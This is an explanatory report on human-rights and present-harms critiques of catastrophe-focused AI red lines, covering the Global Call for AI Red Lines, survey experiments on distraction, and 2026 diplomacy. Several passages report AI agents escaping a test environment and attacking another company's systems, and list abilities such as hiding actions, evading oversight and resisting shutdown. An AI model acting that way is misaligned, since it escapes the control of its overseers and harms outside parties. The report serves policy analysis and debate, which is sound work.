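# Present-harms and human-rights critiques of catastrophe-focused AI red lines

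## What AI red lines are and what the critics object to

An AI red line is a prohibition on a use or behavior of AI that holds under all circumstances. Most AI rules instead attach conditions, such as requiring a company to test a system before selling it or the police to get a judge's approval before using one. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organization of national parliaments, reports growing scientific and political support for the view that some uses and capabilities of AI are too dangerous to permit at all. It names four main areas of concern: offensive cyber capabilities, help for non-experts with biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation that undermines democracy, and the loss of human control over highly autonomous systems.

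Those four do not include surveillance, discrimination or military targeting, where AI already does damage. AI ethics researchers and human-rights organizations have focused their criticism on that gap. However, the text of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, does mention systematic human rights violations among its risks.

### Two kinds of red line

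A use-based red line restricts what people or institutions may do with AI, such as conduct mass surveillance. Fast Company South Africa's *The time for AI self-regulation is over* (2025) gives another example, a ban on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. A behavior-based red line restricts what an AI system does or is able to do, regardless of who runs it, such as a ban on systems that copy themselves to other computers without authorization. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025) draws the same distinction, between harmful uses of AI by humans and harmful autonomous behavior by AI systems.

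The distinction between the two is less sharp than the definitions suggest. Legislators who want to stop AI from helping to make biological weapons could forbid people from seeking such help, or forbid companies from releasing a model that can give it. The first ban would apply to malicious users, while the second would apply to developers, possibly before anyone has been harmed.

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The phrase covers everything from one company losing control of its software to humanity as a whole losing control of AI. For the larger event to happen, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), AI would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which the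 article cites, judged that AI systems at the time could not cause such an event. Much of the dispute arises because listeners assume the larger event when speakers mean a smaller one.

Present harms are harms from AI already in use, such as discrimination, surveillance and faulty military targeting. Two kinds of military technology come up repeatedly in the dispute. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets or suspects while a person formally decides. An officer who approves a long list of its suggestions in a few seconds each may be deciding very little, but a ban on autonomous weapons would not prohibit the software.

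### From the 2023 statement to autumn 2026

The tension between people who worry about AI's immediate harms and people who worry about more powerful future systems goes back several years, but open letters, social media and press coverage later made it much more visible (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023). The letter that most shaped the debate came out on May 30, 2023. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), it was a single sentence calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The sentence did not mention present harms, but the press release described action on the damage AI was already doing as "crucial," and in it the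 center's director, Dan Hendrycks, spoke of misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks.

Objections followed within a day. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply on the website fast.ai, argued that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should have shut down their data centers at once and handed everything over to governments. In June the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI posed risks in the present. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, quotes their conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive," and their suggestion that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms attract investment and weakens the case for regulation.

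The fullest early list of present harms is in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, by Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. They named wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care, wage theft by software that manages workers, and the traumatic, badly paid work of labeling data. They also argued that language models understand nothing and cannot reason, and compared them to enormous Magic 8 Balls, the fortune-telling toy. That comparison is hard to maintain after the events of 2026, but the list of harms does not depend on what language models can do.

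Millar (2026), in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*, lists those events in order. In July, OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of AI agents that had escaped a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. On September 8, a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic with a warning about the industry's attitude to safety. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected gradual and manageable progress, now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

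Critics almost immediately repeated their reply from 2023. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms." Lennard found the timing suspicious because the executives spoke just as opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. Two days later, Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), described the warnings as a bid for investment, on the reasoning that a technology able to destroy everyone must also be worth a massive share of society's resources. For "The AI Safety Debate Has Lost the Plot," published in November, WIRED asked ten experts about their real fears. One was Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the industry.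 According to the institute's *Press* page, Khlaaf distinguished real safety concerns from unsubstantiated claims about extinction and pointed to the standards and methods of the established field of risk assessment.

### The four claims

Critics make four claims, often several at once. One, the diversion claim, is that attention to catastrophe reduces attention to, or action on, present harms. *Nature*'s editors, Hanna and Bender, Lennard and Seymour all hold some version of it. Because this is a claim about cause and effect, motives cannot settle it. Warnings of catastrophe could divert attention from data centers even if the scientists issuing them are sincere and don't intend that effect, and could fail to divert it even if executives issue them for selfish reasons.

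In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. In their version, it does so through four effects: it raises hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debate, allows companies to turn public discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. They asked whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would then distract anyone. For example, they thought it more likely that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry about extinction. On legislation, they noted that California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They found the argument largely unsupported but conceded that some distraction is possible.

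Their examples show that politicians can act on present harms while others talk of extinction. They cannot show how much more those politicians would have done if there had been less talk of extinction. One author also works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned in 2023 for a pause in AI development. Better evidence would come from experiments in which only some people read about catastrophe, as researchers in Zurich did, or from records of budgets and bills before and after a surge of alarm. Lower concern about present harms among those who read about catastrophe, or money moved from discrimination cases to extinction research, would support the claim, while equal or higher concern would count against it.

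Public attention to a harm can also persist without leading to action. Mulgan's *The AI distraction machine* (2026) argues that leading technology firms back work on the safety of large models nearly always as an alternative to legislation rather than a complement to it. If that is right, the public could worry about surveillance as much as ever while the rules on it never arrive. Events in autumn 2026 give only a rough indication of whether talk of extinction diverts public attention. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observes that jobs, electricity costs and data centers had turned many Americans against AI well before the wider public began to discuss extinction. The protest did not stop in September. The events on the AI Now Institute's list include a People's AI Assembly in New York in October, around which Mayor Zohran Mamdani backed a major expansion of the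 state's data center moratorium. This is evidence against a strong version of the diversion claim, but not against a weak one.

Human-rights organizations argue that national-security exemptions make use-based red lines ineffective, and they make this argument notably about the European Union's AI Act. These exemptions take security or defense activities out of a law's scope, which the organizations say frees the agencies best placed to carry out mass surveillance. The first evidence to consider is the wording of the exemption, including whether it covers everything a government labels as security and who decides on the label. A documented case of an agency using the exemption to do what the law forbids others to do would strongly support the claim. The claim would be weaker if courts, data-protection law or human rights treaties still restrained the same agencies. A lack of known cases would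 prove little, because much of this work is secret.

Human-rights lawyers and advocates also argue that prohibitions should rest on human rights law rather than on catastrophe thresholds, which are levels of capability or expected damage that trigger a restriction. This legal-basis claim is partly a value judgment that no finding could overturn, but whether rights law can provide a workable basis for prohibitions is testable. Its central test, necessity and proportionality, requires that any restriction of a right serve a legitimate aim, be needed for that aim, and go no further than the aim justifies. Court rulings that stopped an AI system on this ground would support the claim, as would serious harms, such as a wrongful arrest, that are too small to reach any catastrophe threshold.

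It faces two difficulties. First, judging proportionality means weighing interests, so the result may change from case to case, whereas a red line is supposed to hold in every case (though a few rights, such as freedom from torture, allow no exceptions). Second, a model that copies itself to an outside server may not yet have violated any identifiable person's rights, even though a regulator may want to stop it early.

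Critics argue that behavior-based red lines shift responsibility from companies and states to machines. OpenAI's July incident, for example, can be described as agents escaping and attacking, or as a company failing to contain its own software. Boyan Milanov, a researcher at the AI Now Institute, took the second view of rogue AI behavior in October, arguing that companies are responsible for failures to apply standard cybersecurity protocols. Whether the criticism holds depends mostly on legal drafting. The critics have a point if a proposed ban only prohibits AI systems from replicating and names no one who would pay a fine or lose a license. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which came out of a series of meetings between AI scientists, is a counterexample because it makes developers responsible for demonstrating that their systems will not cross the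 lines.

A related argument holds that AI is dangerous only when combined with human failings such as recklessness or greed, so policy should address those failings. Swoboda and colleagues reply that if every accident counts as human failure when traced back far enough, the argument is true but uninformative. Similarly, every AI system has people or firms involved in making or using it, so when assigning responsibility, it is more useful for lawmakers to ask which of them could have prevented the harm.

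One of these claims can hold while another fails. If experiments showed that reading about extinction makes people more worried about surveillance, that would weaken the diversion claim, but an intelligence agency could still rely on its exemption. Similarly, a treaty on self-copying AI that placed strict duties on developers would answer the responsibility claim, but the years spent negotiating it might still have crowded out a treaty on facial recognition.

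### Where the critics disagree

McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, describes a range of competing voices, while many reports describe two camps. The critics of catastrophe talk also differ among themselves. Hanna and Bender reject the catastrophe scenarios outright as a "fantasy of all-powerful machines" built on junk science. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil are more measured. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found a fragmented literature with bold, often unsubstantiated claims. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, dismisses extinction by 2030 but accepts that AI poses many real risks.

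Other critics want catastrophic risk to stay on the agenda but with less prominence. In *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives*, a position paper for the advocacy organization AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) take long-term risks seriously but object to making artificial general intelligence, or human-level AI, the sole focus. They think extreme optimism and extreme pessimism both neglect the question of who is responsible. In *The AI Red Line Challenge*, Randolph and Rotenberg (2024) of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a network of policy experts and human rights advocates, support red lines. They find it harder to decide which systems no one should build or deploy.

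These differences determine which replies answer which critics. Price replies to *Nature* that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit for a danger to the whole species. Amodei has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent, and Hinton at 10 to 20 percent, though Hinton also told CNN that anyone who offers such numbers is making a wild guess. Even if these estimates were a thousand times too high, the danger would still be far above Price's limit. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to drop the subject altogether, but it does not answer Loi and colleagues, who already accept the long-term risk, or an advocate who objects that a surveillance ban exempts the security services.

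## The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines addresses both catastrophe and human rights in one demand. Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced it on September 22, 2025, at the UN's 80th anniversary meeting. Its signatories want governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. They ask for lines clear enough to verify and thresholds that apply to every provider of advanced AI.

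Three organizations lead the campaign, according to Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, is a Paris nonprofit that works to prevent major AI risks. The Future Society advises governments on AI policy, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, does technical research on keeping powerful AI beneficial. None of the three is a human-rights organization, but some prominent signatories, such as former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Mary Robinson, come from that field.

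More than 200 people and 70 organizations signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines at its launch. By the end of July 2026, the signatories included more than 300 prominent people and 90 organizations. Among them were Hinton and Bengio, the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Daron Acemoglu, and a few senior employees of AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Gary Marcus also signed, although he dismisses predictions of extinction by 2030.

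### The proposed bans

The campaign gives ten examples of red lines, six on how people use AI and four on how AI systems behave. It does not endorse any of them in particular because, it says, scientists and diplomats will have to work out the definitions together.

The campaign's first example of a banned use is in nuclear command, where no government should let AI make launch decisions or other critical command decisions. The United States and China accepted this principle in 2024. The campaign would also ban weapons that kill people without meaningful human control and clear human accountability, which are the subject of separate treaty talks. Another proposed ban covers mass surveillance and social scoring, in which authorities rate people by their behavior. The campaign points out that all 193 UNESCO members adopted a recommendation in 2021 that calls for this ban. However, the recommendation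 is not binding, so a government could vote for it and continue its mass surveillance.

The remaining examples involve deception or manipulation. They would prohibit AI systems from letting users believe they are talking to a human. They would also prohibit using AI to generate child sexual abuse material or to manipulate minors, and using systems that are demonstrably more persuasive than human experts to manipulate large populations at once, for example before an election. The example on children also includes a demand for impact assessments before release, which is an ordinary regulatory condition and not a red line in the strict sense.

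The campaign seems to have added two of these examples, children's safety and mass persuasion, after the launch. Neither was among the eight that a supporter of the call listed in *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*, an interview that the civil-society alliance CIVICUS published before the campaign's first big test in February 2026.

Two of the four behavior-based examples concern help for attackers. One would prohibit the uncontrolled release of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure, including agents that can autonomously carry out every stage of an attack on a well-defended target. The other would prohibit deploying systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction. The last two examples concern loss of control. One would prohibit systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorization. The other, which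 the campaign calls the "termination principle," would prohibit systems that people could not shut down immediately after losing meaningful control of them.

All four examples ban release, deployment or development, which are things that companies and governments do. This weakens the claim that behavior-based red lines shift responsibility to machines, although none of the examples specifies who would be penalized.

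### How enforcement would work

In the campaign's outline, a treaty would set common rules so that companies could not escape them by moving to a laxer country. National regulators would license advanced systems, audit them and punish violations. An international technical body, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, could check that systems from any country comply.

The difficult part is deciding what the inspectors would test. In *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an explainer for the campaign on the OECD's AI policy site, supporters propose drawing two boundaries for each banned behavior, one marking what is definitely acceptable and the other what is definitely not. Policymakers and experts would narrow the gray area between them by working through cases. Self-replication is fairly easy to define this way because it involves identifiable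 actions. "Power-seeking" is much harder, since an AI system that asks for more computing power may only be trying to finish its user's task.

Once the definition is precise enough, developers would have to show in advance that their systems will not cross the line. The explainer acknowledges that developers of today's large language models probably could not do so. Nobody can reliably trace why such a model produces a particular output, and people keep finding prompts that get around its safeguards. The explainer proposes that developers go back and design systems they can prove safe, just as the operator of a nuclear plant must show an extremely low risk of failure before starting the reactor. Taken literally, that burden of proof would keep many current models off the market, which is a much larger demand than a short list of forbidden behaviors suggests.

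This kind of testing would also do little about surveillance, because an inspector who examines a model cannot tell what a police force will do with it. The supporters' partial solution is to require that AI systems be unable by design to conduct public surveillance, even when a user instructs them to. That might stop someone from using a commercial assistant to track the neighbors, but an intelligence agency could still build its own system. That case would still require a ban on surveillance use and someone with access to the agency.

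### Wording for a broad coalition

The Global Call for AI Red Lines opens by warning of engineered pandemics, disinformation, manipulation of individuals including children, security threats, mass unemployment and "systematic human rights violations." It does not mention extinction. One of the organizers said after the launch that the omission was deliberate, because the word would have kept most of the heads of state and organizations from signing. The organizers wrote instead about losing meaningful human control. They see that loss as the step before most of the worst outcomes, including extinction, and early signatories had told them that policymakers found it more concrete.

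The phrase "meaningful human control" suited a mixed coalition because people who fear a machine takeover and people who fear unaccountable drones can both sign a demand for it. It was already used in the debate over autonomous weapons, where it refers to a person's judgment over the use of force. Coalitions rarely require their members to share a motive, and the signatories worried about surveillance signed a text that mentions their concern, though a skeptic might object that they lent their names to a campaign about extinction.

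The launch press release gives the critics stronger evidence. In it, the campaign described recent cases of AI-driven delusion and suicide as "only early glimpses of far greater dangers that lie ahead." The campaign thus used deaths that had already occurred as evidence of future dangers, which is what Lennard and other critics object to. However, the campaign later added children's safety to its list, which suggests that the list can expand to cover present harms as well as future ones.

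### Six areas of convergence

Between October 2025 and the spring of 2026 the campaign held six workshops in five countries, most of them alongside larger events. The London workshop drew 76 experts from 16 countries. The workshops brought officials from the European Union, Britain, Brazil, India, Japan and elsewhere together with AI company researchers, technical experts and civil-society leaders. The campaign reports that the same six areas of risk came up independently at every workshop: help with CBRN weapons, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety.

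The six areas do not include surveillance, discrimination or predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crimes will happen or who will commit them. Seven of the campaign's ten examples fit into the six areas. The exceptions are nuclear command, impersonation (unless it counts as manipulation), and mass surveillance with social scoring. Discrimination and predictive policing are not among the ten examples either.

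The word "independently" may be too strong, since one campaign convened all six workshops and had already published its own examples. Surveillance could have come up at as many as five of the workshops and still missed the list.

The list covers harms that are happening now, such as manipulation and harm to children, as well as catastrophes. Its gap is narrower than critics sometimes suggest, and consists mostly of harm that public authorities do to people under their own jurisdiction. A plausible explanation is that officials attended the workshops, and their governments run the police forces and intelligence agencies that a surveillance ban would restrain. This would explain the gap without assuming that concern about extinction distracted anyone.

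A year after the launch, during the General Assembly, CeSIA and The Future Society joined AI Safety Connect, a group that organizes meetings on AI safety, in issuing its *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. The statement again mentions systematic human rights violations, but its first demand is a limit on recursive self-improvement until it can be done safely. The organizers reason that every risk takes time to address and that self-improving AI would leave institutions even further behind. They add that Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, has also asked companies to limit recursive self-improvement.

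This argument for putting loss of control first is strongest for harms that grow with AI's abilities, such as manipulation. It is weaker for a facial recognition system that a city's police installed years ago, because slower progress at the leading companies would not help the people that system misidentifies.

### Who signed and who did not

At the end of July 2026, the campaign's list of organizations did not include Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, Access Now, ARTICLE 19, AlgorithmWatch, the AI Now Institute or the European Digital Rights network. Many signatory organizations work mainly on AI safety, including the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and PauseAI. The campaign's *Individual Signatories* list includes the heads of several more AI safety organizations, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and ControlAI.

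Some rights groups did sign, though they are smaller or work mainly in one region. They include Paradigm Initiative, which works on digital rights in Africa, and the Manushya Foundation in Thailand. Thibaut Bruttin, the director general of Reporters Without Borders, signed as an individual.

A missing signature is weak evidence of opposition, since an organization may never have been invited or may avoid joint statements. Global Partners Digital, a human-rights group that works on internet policy, is also missing from the list, but it announced in *Drawing the Line* (2026) that it would call for AI red lines at the UN's July meeting in Geneva. It wanted to prohibit systems and uses that pose unacceptable risks to human rights. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* records a separate red-lines consultation held by two digital-rights coalitions and the UN human rights office.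 So by mid-2026 at least two efforts were using the same term, and the large rights groups' absence from the Global Call is better evidence of who led it than of whether those groups favor bans.

### What governments agreed in 2026

The campaign had proposed steps for meeting its deadline. States could endorse initial red lines at the AI Impact Summit in India in February, and the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance could produce a clear list in July. By the end of December, either the General Assembly would consider a resolution inviting negotiations or a group of willing states would start them.

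The route failed at the first step. The campaign's progress account mentions a workshop in Delhi during the summit, but no state endorsing red lines. Global Partners Digital warned after the summit that AI governance was "drifting into a void."

Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that G7 leaders adopted nine declarations at their June meeting in Évian, France. In one, the leaders called for a safer digital space for minors and committed to age-appropriate AI and joint measures against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Their other AI discussions centered on supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. The leaders therefore made the most progress on a present harm, though one that hardly any government would defend.

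The Global Dialogue followed in Geneva on July 6 and 7, with delegations from 163 countries, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. IISD, a sustainable development research institute, reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres listed safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as his four priorities in his address. The UN's account of the same agenda, UN Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust*, makes human rights central in policing, health care, justice and social services.

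The red lines raised in the speech are not among the meeting's areas of agreement. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a page from the UN's technology office, lists four areas of emerging convergence identified by the two diplomats who chaired the meeting: AI's promise for development, the divides between countries in computing power and skills, respect for human rights and especially the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation. None of these is a prohibition, and human rights are included, but only as something that governments must "consider" throughout the life of an AI system.

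This result fits poorly with the idea that fear of catastrophe has taken over the international agenda. The UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting. Tanner and colleagues note that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Any diversion from human rights in Geneva came at least as much from many countries' desire for more AI as from fear of what it might do.

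The UN's new scientific panel on AI did not supply a list of red lines either, though the campaign had hoped it would publish a brief on them. Its chairs, Bengio and Ressa, both signed the Global Call, but they declined to make policy recommendations because they thought this would politicize the panel's evidence. The panel plans briefs on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments. The next Dialogue is in New York in May 2027, after the campaign's deadline.

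The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reports that leaders at the General Assembly in September urged binding safety measures for advanced AI. Their text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), carried the names of leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries and of the president of the European Commission. The United States, China and Britain were not among them. The leaders called for mandatory testing before release and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that would bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed." The Global Call, by contrast, would prohibit crossing its red lines.

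A week later, six American companies signed a White House accord on AI safety practices. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that its commitments are voluntary.

On November 9 in Paris, nine governments, including Britain, France, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the agreement closest to the campaign's demands. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), they promise common methods for evaluating models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control. Developers also commit to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. This resembles the termination principle, but the companies do not promise to stop developing a model they could not shut down. The declaration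 does not mention human rights, surveillance or discrimination.

CeSIA, one of the Global Call's lead organizers, complained that the declaration was too weak, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The signatories had not agreed on shared limits for risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. CeSIA's complaint about catastrophe policy closely resembles the one human-rights groups make about surveillance policy, that governments endorse the concern without adopting a ban.

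On November 30 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to adopt a "Manchester Compact." The UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of "bad actors." These guardrails are goals that rule out no specific use or behavior, and they don't address what elected governments themselves may do with AI. By early December the General Assembly had not adopted a resolution on red lines, and no group of states had opened talks on a treaty.

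### The lowest common denominator

The campaign responds to those who find its list too narrow that red lines are the "lowest common denominator" on which states can agree. It argues that even rival governments have a common interest in avoiding disasters that would cross their borders. It cites the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, which the superpowers negotiated during the Cold War.

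This is a good reason to begin with engineered pandemics, and it also explains why surveillance is not among the six areas. A government that monitors its own citizens does not expect the harm to cross a border, and may not regard it as a harm at all. But anyone who accepts this argument must also accept much of what the critics say. If a ban requires agreement among all the major powers, abuses that some of them commit will always come last. The results of 2026 also count against the strategy on its own terms, because governments had not yet agreed to prohibit even the dangers they supposedly all want to avoid.

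The campaign also cites as a precedent the 1997 treaty against landmines, which middle powers and civil society produced although the largest military powers refused to join. A similar treaty on the most advanced AI would leave much of it uncovered if the United States and China stayed out. The UN panel's report, as summarized by Tanner and colleagues, puts the American share of computing power among the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at about 75 percent and the Chinese share at about 15 percent. A ban on mass surveillance depends much less on those two countries. Any state that adopted one and applied it to its own security services would protect its residents from those services, whether or not the United States and China signed.

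## Experiments on whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms

The simplest version of the diversion claim is that people who hear about extinction will worry less about the harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain and found little support for it. An institutional version of the claim concerns summit agendas, laws and budgets, and there is much less evidence on it.

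### Three experiments from Zurich

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online survey experiments in the first half of 2024. They registered their hypotheses beforehand, which made it harder to choose hypotheses to fit the results. The participants, none of whom took part twice, were 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

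Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Another read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across topics.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1, the researchers asked about "capability," meaning how likely AI was to cause a problem or be able to cause it. They came to suspect that this question mixed up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it occurred. They used all three questions in Study 3.

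The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings, with adjusted P values in brackets. A P value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The adjustment accounts for the greater chance of flukes when researchers test many hypotheses (69 in this case). By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as significant.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
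|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks (1–5) | +0.28 (below 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| Capability to cause existential risks (1–10) | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| Capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Capability to cause immediate harms (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
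| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

People who read headlines about extinction thought AI more capable of causing it, so the headlines did have some effect. In Study 1 they also thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms, the opposite of what distraction would produce. Every group in Study 3 rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and about equally serious.

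One result weakly supports the critics. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed significance. Study 3 was larger and found a small, insignificant rise, which is good reason to doubt the fall. But Study 3 did not repeat Study 2 exactly. It had no British participants, so it could not detect an effect limited to Britain, and it asked people to rate every statement instead of one chosen at random. Its unadjusted P value of 0.45 is also compatible with a real fall of up to about 0.2 points. A strong effect of this kind on American readers therefore seems unlikely, but a weak one is possible.

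### What five headlines cannot show

Participants read the headlines once and answered straight away. People who hear about extinction for weeks, as many Americans did in autumn 2026, might react differently or lose interest in the subject altogether. Loss of control was also easier to dismiss as science fiction at the time of the fieldwork, more than two years before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

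A more basic problem is that the ratings did not force participants to choose between risks. A participant could rate every risk nine out of ten, but a legislator with limited time has to choose which risks to address. The first two studies included some measures closer to a choice, such as a ranking of risks and a petition to sign, but Hoes and Gilardi based their test of distraction on the ratings. The wording also suits future dangers better than present ones, since it makes little sense to ask how serious discrimination would be "if it were to occur" when courts are already hearing cases about it.

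The paper's title therefore goes further than its evidence. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said more carefully that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. That is a fair reading of the data on individuals' alertness, but the experiments did not cover how governments spend their money and time.

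### Which warnings make people act

Talk of extinction may also fail to distract people because it doesn't hold their attention for long. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, wanted to know which messages about AI would make people sign a petition or contact their representative. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans, using 18 messages on six themes. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling.

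Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also scored highly. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, although it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Present harms did not consistently do better than future ones, since weapons of mass destruction did moderately well while inequality and mental health did poorly. The test did not include surveillance or discrimination as themes, so it does not directly show how the main concerns of human-rights organizations would have done.

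The test makes it less plausible that extinction gripped people so strongly in 2025 that it crowded out their other worries, though it did not measure whether a message about extinction lowers concern about anything else. Trippenbach and colleagues add that Google searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

The researchers work for campaign and advocacy organizations and consider extinction a real danger. They advise talking to the public about jobs and children, because this would create political demand for rules on AI risk in general. They would thus use present harms to draw attention to catastrophe, the reverse of what the critics describe. This may not reassure critics, because a campaign could win support by talking about children and then use it to push for rules on frontier models that leave children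 no safer.

### The argument, premise by premise

Talk of extinction might draw governments away from present harms even if the public keeps caring about them. Swoboda and colleagues set out the distraction argument as two premises and a conclusion. The first premise is that talk of extinction has the four effects on investment, executives' influence, public framing and legislation. The second is that, if it has these effects, it distracts from present harms. The conclusion that it does distract from them follows logically, so the argument's soundness depends on whether the premises are true.

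Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that talk of extinction caused this growth, and they point out that more investment could also pay for work on present problems.

They accept that technology executives are prominent in the debate and that executives who lobby for self-regulation could distract from present harms. But they think this influence comes from money and power the executives already had. They note that tobacco and energy executives have typically played risks down and still dominated policy discussions.

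Swoboda and colleagues had little evidence on framing. They cite Google's decision to take an image generator offline in 2024 after it produced historically inaccurate pictures, which suggests that companies worry about present embarrassments. They also cite a whistleblower complaint that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about risks, which a company that wanted to exploit fear of AI would be unlikely to do. These are only two cases, though, and the warnings from Amodei, Altman and Musk in September 2026 make the pattern of executives warning about AI easier to find than it was when Swoboda and colleagues wrote, whatever the executives' motives.

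The premise about politicians has also gained some support since January 2025, when it was easy to counter by citing California's deepfake laws and President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and job displacement. The Paris Declaration of November 2026, by contrast, omits discrimination. It is not a law, and its signatories might never have addressed discrimination anyway, but it shows governments focusing mainly on catastrophe.

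Swoboda and colleagues reject the second premise as a general rule because attention is not a fixed quantity, and a person alarmed about one risk of AI may start to notice others. They accept that some cases involve real trade-offs. For example, cleaning biased and toxic material out of training data could be a priority for someone worried about discrimination but nearly useless to someone worried about an AI takeover.

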